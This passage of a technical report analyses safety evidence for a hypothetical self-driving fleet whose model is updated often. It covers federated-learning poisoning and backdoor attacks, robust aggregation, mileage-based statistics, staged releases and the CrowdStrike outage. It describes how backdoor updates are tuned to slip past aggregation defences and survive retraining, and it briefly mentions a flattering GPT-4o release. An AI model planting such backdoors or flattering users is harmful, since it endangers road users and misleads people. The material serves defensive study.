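| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even the plain average is highly robust in practice. That seems too strong for model poisoning, since losing ten percentage points of accuracy when one unit in 10,000 is compromised would ruin many products. Their conclusion is better supported for systems with a simple defence. With robust rules, attacks by 1% of the units lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, and norm clipping protected as well as more elaborate rules. Limiting the amount of data per unit was also highly effective against data poisoning. For groups of up to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals, data poisoning had no effect even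 on the plain average. They considered model poisoning unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

These results cover only untargeted poisoning, which aims at general degradation, and do not show that clipping stops backdoors.

The same percentages also represent fewer cars in a small fleet. In a fleet of 4,000, one car is 0.025%, more than twice the share in the last column of the table. If four cars are bad and the server picks 100 at random for each round, about one round in ten will include at least one bad car. Each bad car in that round will make up 1% of the contributors.

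The argument that attackers can control only a few units also assumes that they must break into units one by one. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, note that malware or a compromised software update can infect many devices at once. Cars that run the same software share its security flaws, so one flaw could expose all 4,000, as in a common-cause failure.

### What experiments in 2025 and 2026 found

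Mouri and colleagues tested untargeted attacks in which the malicious units never communicate and do not know which defence the server uses. Their method got past eight defences, including five robust aggregation rules, on six datasets. This weakens the argument that large attacks are impractical because they require coordination, but not the argument that they require too many units. Earlier attacks typically needed around 20% of the units, which would be 200,000 devices in a system of a million.

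*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most severe test of backdoor defences. It assumes an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, its settings and all the honest updates before sending anything. In experiments with 20 units, on datasets including CIFAR-10, this attacker defeated 13 defences using at most four bad units, and sometimes only one. Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures by how far a bad update lies from the honest ones. Rules such as Krum and clipping deal with large deviations but let small ones through. Further training on clean data removes weak backdoors but has trouble with strong ones. An attacker can therefore aim for an update close enough to the honest ones to pass the rules, with a backdoor strong enough to survive further training.

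Combining both types of defence narrows that gap, and the three best combinations withstood every attack in the study. However, the server needed a small set of clean examples, such as 2,000 images, for the further training. A car developer probably has such data, but a keyboard developer that adopted federated learning to avoid collecting it might not. A group of 20 units, where each unit makes up 5% of the total, also resembles a consortium of hospitals more than a fleet of cars.

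Attacks are weaker under less favourable conditions. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) compared idealised experiments with more practical ones, in which the server picked units at random and the units' data differed. Several backdoors that almost always succeeded in the idealised setting became unreliable in the practical one. They often also reduced the model's normal accuracy, which would make them easier to notice. The study still describes backdoors as a real threat, although a more selective one than earlier work suggested.

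The number of malicious contributions explains much of the variation in how often backdoor attacks succeed. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) ran 875 federated training runs on image tasks, including CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They found that having more attackers accounted for most of the gain that earlier studies had reported when several units each planted one piece of a backdoor's trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate in all 30 configurations tested, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. In one setting, a single attacker who contributed four times had a success rate within 6.1 points of that of four attackers. The server should therefore limit how often each unit takes part, as well as the size of its updates.

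Lian and colleagues also found that models trained on pieces of a trigger often reacted to a single piece, with a median success rate 86% as high as for the whole trigger. A test of a defence that uses only the whole trigger could miss this. Twelve of the 19 earlier studies they reviewed did not report how long a backdoor lasted after the attackers stopped. In one study that did, the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits and 57.8% of the time on traffic signs after 120 rounds of honest training. A backdoor may therefore remain in the model for many versions after the bad car that introduced it is removed from the fleet.

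The defences are hard to rank from this literature. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test suite because differing set-ups, coding errors and unrealistic assumptions had prevented fair comparisons. It found that existing defences failed in previously unknown ways under practical conditions. A year later, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still reported that studies used inconsistent datasets, attack settings and measures. The experiments mostly test image classification on standard datasets. A fleet of driving models would have larger networks, more varied data and fewer units than a phone keyboard deployment, so none of the success rates carries over directly.

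### What a safety engineer may claim

The safest claim is the limit that clipping puts on bad updates, because it follows from arithmetic and requires no assumption about honest data. If the server clips every update to length τ and gives equal weight to n units, replacing k honest updates with bad ones moves the average by at most 2kτ/n in that round. In the earlier example, one bad unit moves it by at most 0.004. The engineer must show that the clipping works as intended and justify the figure for k. With secure aggregation, the claim also depends on the soundness of the cryptographic proofs.

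The theorems for the median and the trimmed mean guarantee more but are harder to apply. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median applies only if the share of bad units, plus a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to units, is below one half. For a million parameters and 4,000 cars, that term is at least about 16, so the theorem does not apply. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the median's error can also grow with the square root of the number of parameters, unless honest updates meet stricter conditions. The median may still work well on a large network, but the evidence for that comes from experiments.

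Allouah and colleagues' impossibility theorem rules out the claim that a fleet with varied data can tolerate "any minority" of bad units. Engineers should instead estimate how much the data differs among the honest cars.

An experiment supports a statement such as "with 1% of units bad, these five attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point on this dataset". That result does not cover untested attacks, and Fenaux and colleagues' results show how badly a defence can do against an attacker who has studied it. The experiment also needs repeating when the model, the aggregation rule or the mix of units changes.

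Theorems and tests of this kind do not limit physical harm. The theorems bound a distance between lists of parameters, or the average error over honest data, and a small change in either can completely alter the model's behaviour in a rare situation. Suppose a backdoor makes the model miss stop signs with a certain mark, which appear in one image in a million. Measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.0001 percentage points. If the invented fleet met such a sign once per 100,000 miles, its cars would miss six stop signs a day. The number of injuries would depend on speed, traffic and whether anything else on the car intervened, and the mathematics of aggregation includes none of these factors.

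## How much safety evidence survives an update

Driving on public roads provides direct evidence of physical harm, but an update may replace a version before it has driven far. The claims a developer can make about a new version therefore depend on how much evidence its own miles provide and how much of the older record still applies.

### What failure-free miles can show

Suppose a version causes deaths at an unknown rate of λ per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

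P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one death in those miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a developer would need about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

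At 600,000 miles a day, the hypothetical fleet would need only about 458 days to drive 275 million miles. But if the developer updates the model every 42 days, the fleet drives 25.2 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on a version's death rate would be about 11.9 per 100 million miles, nearly 11 times the human rate. The fleet would need about 43,700 cars to drive 275 million miles between updates.

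A safe version can easily fail this test. One that is twice as safe as human drivers would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance required rises to 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take the hypothetical fleet 40 years to collect at the human rate.

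### Adding up the miles of earlier versions

One remedy is to add up the miles driven by successive versions. Eleven versions of the fleet's model would drive 277.2 million miles, and if nobody died, the formula would give a limit of 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles.

That limit applies to the average rate across all eleven versions, weighted by their miles. If no version was worse than the one before it, the latest is at least as safe as the average, so the limit applies to it too. Without that assumption, the first ten versions could have been perfect and the eleventh could have had a rate of 11.9, and the chance of a clean record would still be 5%. The earlier versions' records are therefore evidence about the eleventh only if the developer has some reason to connect them.

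In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that Waymo needed about 300 million miles without a death. He estimated that this would take about 20 years, when Waymo was providing 50,000 rides a week. At its current 4 million miles a week, it would take about 75 weeks. Koopman described the assumption that software updates never create a new defect as "wildly favorable." Waymo's growth does not justify that assumption, and the retraining experiments on driving planners described earlier count against it.

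### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Bayesian inference can combine the old version's record with a degree of confidence in the new version. It starts from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the new data arrive, and updates those probabilities as the data come in. When failures are rare, the result can depend heavily on the prior, and few people could defend a precise prior.

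Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. The worst prior puts that 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at a single higher failure probability.

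Before any tests, the worse value could be 1, meaning the system always fails, so the expected failure probability is about 10%. After 1,000 successful tests, that is no longer plausible. The most damaging value is then about 1 in 880, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the system could still have passed every test, and the expected failure probability falls to about 1 in 7,200. Further successful tests bring it closer to 1 in 10,000 but never below, because the assessor never claimed a lower failure probability than that.

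Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to an old system and its replacement. They define c as the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. French railway law relies on a similar idea when it requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent". The assessor also has some doubt, α, about whether the old system meets a stated limit. In the worst case, the two doubts never overlap, so the confidence that the new system meets the old limit is only

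c − α

In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before the new system has passed any tests, its worst-case expected failure probability is 11.1%, over a hundred times that 0.1% limit. A thousand successful tests reduce it to 0.104%, but no number of tests can bring it below 0.1%.

Knowing more about the old system helps, but doubt about the new one still sets a floor. The next table shows results for an assessor who can assign a probability to every possible failure rate of the old system, with an average of 999 failures per million demands. The entries are worst-case expected failures per million demands for the new system. (The last row uses a slightly different distribution with the same average.)

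| Confidence that the new system is no worse | After 1,000 successful tests | After 10,000 | After 100,000 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 673 | 261 | 135 | 105 |
| 99% | 538 | 160 | 39 | 10 |
| 100% | 500 | 138 | 26 | None |

Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, though simpler, is too optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. With the distribution in the last row, ordinary updating after 10,000 successful tests gives 83 failures per million, compared with 138 in the worst case. The new system could be only slightly better than the old one in the range where failures are too rare for the tests to expose.

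### How much doubt the fleet can afford

The same worst-case reasoning applies to the invented fleet. Suppose an old version drives 275 million miles without a death, and the developer treats this as 95% confidence that its rate is at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The developer is also 95% sure that the update made the car no more dangerous. The developer can then be at least 95% − 5%, or 90%, confident that the new version's rate is also within that limit.

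The new version then drives 25.2 million miles without a death. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1.09 and the remaining 10% just above some higher rate T. The 95% limit is the value of T at which the probability of the worse rate has fallen to 5%. If the combined doubt is α, which has to be at least 5% for the formula to apply, then

T = 1.09 + ln(19α / (1 − α)) / n

Here T is in deaths per 100 million miles and n is in hundreds of millions of miles.

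| Combined doubt about the new version | 95% limit after 25.2 million death-free miles | Death-free days needed for a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.09 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 137 |
| 20% | 7.3 | 285 |
| 30% | 9.4 | 384 |

With 10% doubt, the old record improves the limit from 11.9 to 4.1, which is still almost four times the human rate of 1.09. No amount of death-free driving can lower the limit to 1.09, because the true rate might be very slightly higher. Doubt also grows with repeated updates: if each one adds 5 percentage points and the developer learns nothing in between, ten updates add 50.

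The developer therefore needs a good reason to be confident in each update. Its record of past updates can provide one if each update is treated as a trial. If 59 updates in a row have not made the car worse, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next update will make it worse is about 5%. At one update every 42 days, 59 updates take almost seven years. The developer would also have to recognise when an update had made the car worse, which it cannot do from deaths alone, and keep training and testing new versions in much the same way.

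All these calculations assume that miles or tests are independent, but a fleet drives the same streets repeatedly, and a version deployed for 42 days may never drive in snow. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative approach to cases where the assessor doubts that assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived worst-case probabilities that software will keep working without failure. These methods make the uncertainty explicit, but they cannot replace data from conditions the version never encountered.

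### Using fleet data for each car's own conditions

A single failure rate also hides differences between cars. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes dividing the operational design domain into separate conditions. Each car estimates its own mix of conditions from its own miles, and uses the whole fleet's data for the failure rate in each condition. The car's overall rate is the weighted sum

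car's rate = Σ (share of miles in condition i) × (fleet's rate in condition i)

In 42 days, the hypothetical fleet drives 21 million miles on dry roads and 4.2 million on wet roads, with 21 injury crashes in each condition. The rates are 1 crash per million dry miles and 5 per million wet miles, and the fleet average is 1.67. A car that drives half its miles on wet roads has a rate of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 per million, which is 80% above the average. A car that drives 95% of its miles on dry roads has a rate of 1.2 per million.

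Neither car could learn this from its own crashes. Each drives only 6,300 miles in 42 days, and if it has no crashes, the upper limit on its rate is about 476 crashes per million miles. Pooling makes the estimate far more precise, but with 21 wet-road crashes, the 95% range for the wet-road rate is still about 3.1 to 7.6 per million miles. The full method includes this uncertainty in the final answer by treating both the rates and the mix as probability distributions.

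Popov suggests that a developer could use the results to warn or stop only the cars whose conditions make them too dangerous, instead of recalling the whole fleet. The developer could also estimate the risk in a new city from its expected mix of driving conditions. If 40% of miles there were wet, the estimate would be 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. The method would help little in a snowy city if the fleet had never driven in snow.

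The paper's demonstration uses contrived data. Popov looked for real data in American, British and German accident databases, but they lacked the necessary detail. Each of five cars drives 100 miles in total across five conditions, and the starting accident rate in the worst condition averages about one per 150 miles. One car spends 45 of its miles in that condition, so the developer's average for the fleet understates its risk. The example shows how the arithmetic works, but not how accurate the predictions would be on real roads.

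The method also has to be extended for fleets whose model changes. Suppose an update doubles the rate of injury crashes on wet roads from 5 to 10 per million miles. In its first week, the new version drives 700,000 miles on wet roads and has seven injury crashes. Pooling this with the old version's data gives 28 crashes in 4.9 million miles, or 5.7 per million, which is only slightly above the old rate. Counting only the new version gives the correct rate of 10, but with a 95% range of about 4 to 21.

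A car's mix of conditions depends mainly on where and when people use it, so most of the information about that mix survives an update. The failure rates describe the old model and may not hold for the new one. Popov assumes that evidence about the rate in one condition doesn't change the estimates for the others, but acknowledges that a change in driving policy could affect several conditions at once. Retraining is such a change. A developer could keep the mix and give the old rates less weight after each update, but deciding how much less is the same problem as choosing c.

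### Waymo's published record

Waymo has the largest published record of driverless operation, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
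| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The last row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The benefit varied by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires from automated-vehicle companies. Its human benchmark uses police reports and mileage estimates from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. It makes no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. The location adjustment is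 incomplete, and Waymo's mileage data for human drivers do not allow it to correct for time of day.

Crash counts can't be compared fairly without mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a company with more cars on the road can report more crashes even if each car is safer. NHTSA does not require companies to report their miles, though Waymo does so voluntarily.

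The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Police-reportable crashes were only 35% lower in San Francisco, and were 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study supports Waymo's finding on injuries, but its data end in 2024 and cover older software.

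### The dispute over combining versions

Waymo's headline figures combine data from all its software versions. The company says that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and that studies of technologies such as automatic emergency braking often combine data even across manufacturers. It adds that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total.

*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) contains the criticism that matters most for a fleet with frequent updates. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, doubted that a safety record spanning software versions 1.0 to 3.0 could fairly be compared with human driving. Koopman argued that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad release could make the cars dangerous overnight.

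Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, replied that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review. Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough. It says its crash record was never meant for that decision and serves as a later check on whether the process works.

This reply is partly right. A process that has produced many versions with low crash rates deserves more trust than one with no record, and the size of the reduction makes it implausible that most of those versions were worse than human drivers. But a good average could hide a bad version that was in use only briefly, and it cannot rule out a bad release in the future. Discarding all earlier mileage after an update would waste useful evidence, while counting all of it would treat every update as harmless. The conservative calculations above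 fall between these two positions.

Waymo could also publish more detailed results. Its reported total grew by 50.7 million miles in the three months from March to June 2026. At the average rates in the table, Waymo's cars would have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 191 for human drivers. These numbers are large enough for a useful comparison every quarter, although one quarter may include several releases.

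The record is much less informative about deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. Two crashes in that distance are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which could be far below or far above the human average. Victor agreed that there were not yet enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Waymo still does not report them as a separate category. Koopman estimated that clear comparisons would require around 2 billion miles.

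### Less severe crashes and near misses

Less severe crashes happen often enough to reveal some changes before the next update. The table applies Waymo's published rates, and the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, to the 25.2 million miles that the hypothetical fleet drives between updates.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Expected at Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 95 | 17 |
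| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 41 | 7 |
| Serious injury or death | 5 | 0.3 |
| Death | 0.3 | Not published |

If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from Waymo's level, the expected number would rise from 17 to 34. An alarm set at 25 crashes would detect the doubling about 95% of the time, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed. About 24 days without a serious crash would bring the upper limit on the serious-crash rate below the human rate, so the developer could at least show that the new version was better than human drivers on that measure. A doubling of the death rate would almost certainly go unnoticed.

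Near misses provide evidence even faster. One common measure is time to collision, which is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. Two vehicles that are 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres a second have a time to collision of 2 seconds. If the fleet drives 600,000 miles a day and records one such close approach per 1,000 miles, it will record 600 a day, and a 20% rise will stand out within a day. The cause may be the weather rather than the update, so the developer would do better to compare two versions on the road at the same time. Other safety indicators count errors that need not lead to a close approach, such as failures to detect a pedestrian.

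To estimate deaths, the developer has to relate these events to fatal crashes, most simply by a fixed ratio. If deaths fell in proportion to Waymo's injury crashes, the death rate would be 82% below the human figure, or about 0.20 per 100 million miles. If they fell in proportion to serious crashes, it would be about 0.06. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three, and the crash counts don't show which is closer. Ratios from human driving may also not apply to Waymo, because many human deaths involve alcohol, speeding or unworn seat belts.

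Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, is one of the best predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes with other vehicles or objects had a delta-V below 1 mile an hour, so these collisions provide little evidence about the risk of death. A developer could give more weight to severe impacts, but those are the rarest.

Some researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses. They fit a curve to the closest approaches and extend it to the point of collision. According to Popov, one study found that a model combining three measures of conflict between vehicles predicted better than models with only one or two. The method depends on crashes being more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. But a car that fails to detect a stopped lorry may hit it without braking, and without any gradual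 increase in close approaches beforehand.

A developer can link safety evidence across updates by repeating the same simulated tests on every version. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and placed its own system in the simulated cars. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these tests reproduce past fatal crashes, they may miss failures that a retrained model has and human drivers do not.

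Suppose an update to the invented fleet reduces rear-end bumps but makes the cars fail to detect a rare type of stopped lorry, and this failure alone causes 2 deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the human average. Injury crashes and near misses would still fall, and the updated version would have a 60% chance of finishing its 42 days without a death.

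## Staged release, monitoring and limits that do not learn

No practical amount of driving before release can rule out a flaw like the missed lorry, so the developer must also limit the harm a flaw can do before someone finds it. Developers usually give a new version control of real units in steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a typical order: tests on prepared cases, simulation, replay of recorded operation, silent running beside the current version, release to a few units, and release to all. It recommends full release only after the developer has tested the monitoring and the means of reversing the release.

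### Replay and silent running

Replay runs the new version on recordings of earlier drives. It is cheap, repeatable and good at finding old cases that the new version now gets wrong. It cannot reveal a hazard that no car has recorded. Other road users in a recording were reacting to the old version's driving, so the recording no longer applies after the point where the new version would have moved differently.

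Waymo fills part of that gap with simulation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company uses to review a release. One is a predicted collision rate, based on real collisions and near collisions and on simulated variants of them. Waymo compares the prediction with a human benchmark and with earlier releases, but can confirm it with road data only after deployment. The paper does not state the thresholds a release must meet.

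In silent running, or shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data on a real car while the current version drives. The developer compares what the new version would have done with what the current version did. If all 4,000 cars in the invented fleet have the computing power to run both versions, the new one can process 3 million miles of real traffic in five days. This is a good way to find perception errors, such as the new version missing a lorry that the current one detects.

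Silent running does not show how others would have reacted to the new behaviour. If the new version would have merged into a gap where the current version waited, the log shows the driver behind continuing at a steady speed, but not whether that driver would have braked for the merging car. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) concludes that a reliable safety assessment must be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions affect what happens next. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) therefore follows silent running with closed-loop trials on a proving ground.

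Software assistants have the same limitation. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends recording a language model's outputs without acting on them at first, so that experts can check their accuracy. But this stage cannot show whether users would accept or reject the model's suggestions, because users do not see them.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) put a simulated robot arm through six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds. Silent running revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated tests had missed. Installing every upgrade without checks led to a 60% rate of unsafe activations by the final round. With the full series of checks there were no unsafe activations, but task success was 67.4%, compared with 72.9% without checks. Some of the upgrades were deliberately faulty, so these figures do not show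 how often ordinary retraining goes wrong.

### Release to a few cars

A trial on real roads closes the loop, but a small one covers few miles. Suppose an update has a flaw that causes one failure per million miles. If 40 cars receive it and drive 150 miles a day for a week, they cover 42,000 miles, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − e^(−42,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 4.1%

Once all 4,000 cars have the update, the same flaw causes 0.6 failures a day.

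The trial has to cover about 3 million miles (ln(20) million) for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw, by the same arithmetic as the bound for failure-free miles. At 150 miles a day per car, that is about 20,000 car-days, which the developer could reach with 40 cars in 499 days, 666 cars in 30 days, or 2,853 cars in a week. The next table gives the time needed for flaws of different frequencies.

| Frequency of the flaw | 40 cars | 400 cars | 4,000 cars | Failures a day in the whole fleet |
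|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes | 600 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 5 days | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 60 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 50 days | 5 days | 12 hours | 6 |
| 1 per million miles | 499 days | 50 days | 5 days | 0.6 |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 137 years | 14 years | 499 days | 0.006 |

A small trial is therefore a test for frequent flaws. Suppose the developer needs two days to trace a failure and reverse the update. In that time, a flaw that causes a failure once per 1,000 miles would cause about 1,200 failures across the whole fleet, but only 12 among 40 cars. A flaw that causes a failure once per million miles would cause 1.2 further failures across the whole fleet in the same two days, so a small trial would prevent about one.

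Widening the release in steps spreads the risk. If the update goes to 40 cars in the first week, 400 in the second and 2,000 in the third, the chance of having seen the one-in-a-million flaw by the end of each week is 4%, 37% and 92%. There is therefore a 63% chance that the update reaches 2,000 cars, half the fleet, before anyone sees the flaw.

The arithmetic assumes that the trial cars meet the same conditions as the rest. Forty cars in Phoenix will not encounter snow, so the developer should spread them across cities, but a trial in July will still miss winter. A small trial also cannot overload a shared service. Forty cars asking for help in a power cut would not have created the backlog that Waymo had in San Francisco. Favarò and colleagues do consider the planned size of the deployment when setting limits on improper stops and stranded cars. Waymo published their criteria in May 2025,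 seven months before that power cut, so having such a criterion did not ensure that the company foresaw the problem.

### Looking at the data every day

A developer who is widening a release will want to check the results daily, but repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test raise the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single check has a rate of about 19% over ten equally spaced checks of accumulating data. Sequential tests account for repeated checks. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

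The developer first chooses an acceptable event rate, λ₀, and an unacceptable one, λ₁. After m miles with k events, the ratio of the probability of the data under λ₁ to their probability under λ₀ is

R = (λ₁ / λ₀)^k × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)m)

Each event raises R, and each mile without one lowers it. To keep the error rate at about 5% in each direction, the developer reverses the update when R reaches 19, widens the release when R falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues the trial.

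Suppose the current version brakes sharply to avoid a collision 10 times per million miles, and the developer wants to detect a doubling to 20. Each event then doubles R. With 400 cars in the trial, the limits are as follows.

| Day | Events expected at the old rate | Events expected at double the rate | Widen if at most | Reverse if at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
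| 15 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | 13 | 22 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take 26 days. The sequential test takes about 14 days on average if the rate has not changed and about 11 if it has doubled.

The saving is much smaller for rare failures. To distinguish one failure per million miles from one per 10 million, the developer would need 3.3 million miles without a failure before widening the release, because failures are so infrequent at either rate that each day's driving provides little evidence.

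Cars still running the current version can serve as the reference instead of the old rate. If 400 of 4,000 cars have the update and it changes nothing, they should have about 10% of the events. If it doubles their rate, they should have about 18%. A storm raises the counts in both groups, so a sequential test on this share is less likely to give a false alarm about the update.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies that test automated driving, found that they decide whether to proceed by combining requirements, measurements and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. It is still worth setting in advance the limits that would trigger a reversal, since OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o partly because it gave good trial results more weight than a few testers' doubts.

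### The CrowdStrike update

Even a tiny trial would have caught the flaw in CrowdStrike's update of July 2024. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent a small configuration file to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for attacks. The file contained new patterns to look for, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had crashed over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

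CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a sensor feature introduced that February. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This was harmless while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to read that input. One of the patterns sent on 19 July contained a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

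Several layers of testing missed the mismatch for related reasons. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field. So did the first patterns that CrowdStrike released, four of which had worked normally in March and April. Another program, the Content Validator, checked each new file, but its checks were also based on the sensor supplying 21 inputs. When the company sent the July file, it relied on the earlier tests, the validator and the good record of previous releases, none of which was evidence that the sensor could handle a specific value in the 21st field.

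CrowdStrike staged its releases of sensor software. New versions went first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But configuration files skipped these steps and went to all customers at once. If the company had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the problem would have been obvious within minutes.

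The company afterwards corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests with specific values in every field. It also began releasing configuration files in stages. Each new pattern now goes to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a wait at each stage to collect data. Customers can decide when and where to accept it.

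The file contained no AI model, and CrowdStrike describes it as neither code nor a driver. A fleet developer also sends out maps, thresholds and rules for contacting remote assistance. Any of these can affect every car within minutes, so they need the same staged release as a retrained model.

### Going back to an earlier version

Reversing an update limits how long a flaw lasts but does not repair the damage it has already caused. CrowdStrike protected computers that had not yet received the file by withdrawing it, but those that had crashed took longer to recover. The share of Windows sensors back online did not reach about 99% until 29 July.

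Reversing an update also requires the old version to work again, which it may not if maps, data formats or other software have changed since. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, reversal succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where a robot's behaviour drifted after an upgrade. Developers should therefore rehearse reversal with each release. Reversal also brings back every flaw that the update fixed.

### When the update is a safety fix

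Releasing an update slowly prolongs harm when the current version is the dangerous one. Suppose the hypothetical fleet's current version has a flaw that causes one injury per million miles, and an update fixes it. A 50-day trial of the update in 400 cars would have a 95% chance of revealing a new flaw that causes injuries at the same rate. During the trial, the 3,600 cars without the update would cause about 27 injuries.

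Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the update adds a flaw that causes five injuries per million miles. Releasing it to everyone at once would cause an expected 0.3 injuries a day, half as many as keeping the old version would. If the new flaw did appear, the fleet would cause about three injuries a day, and the developer could reverse the update within days. On these numbers, a long trial is more dangerous than releasing the update to everyone at once.

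That does not justify skipping the trial altogether, because the update could also contain a flaw that stops or crashes every car at once. A short trial catches most such flaws. One day with 40 cars and another with 400 would cover 66,000 miles, enough for a 95% chance of revealing any flaw that shows up at least once per 22,000 miles. The cars still waiting for the update would cause about 1.1 injuries over the two days.

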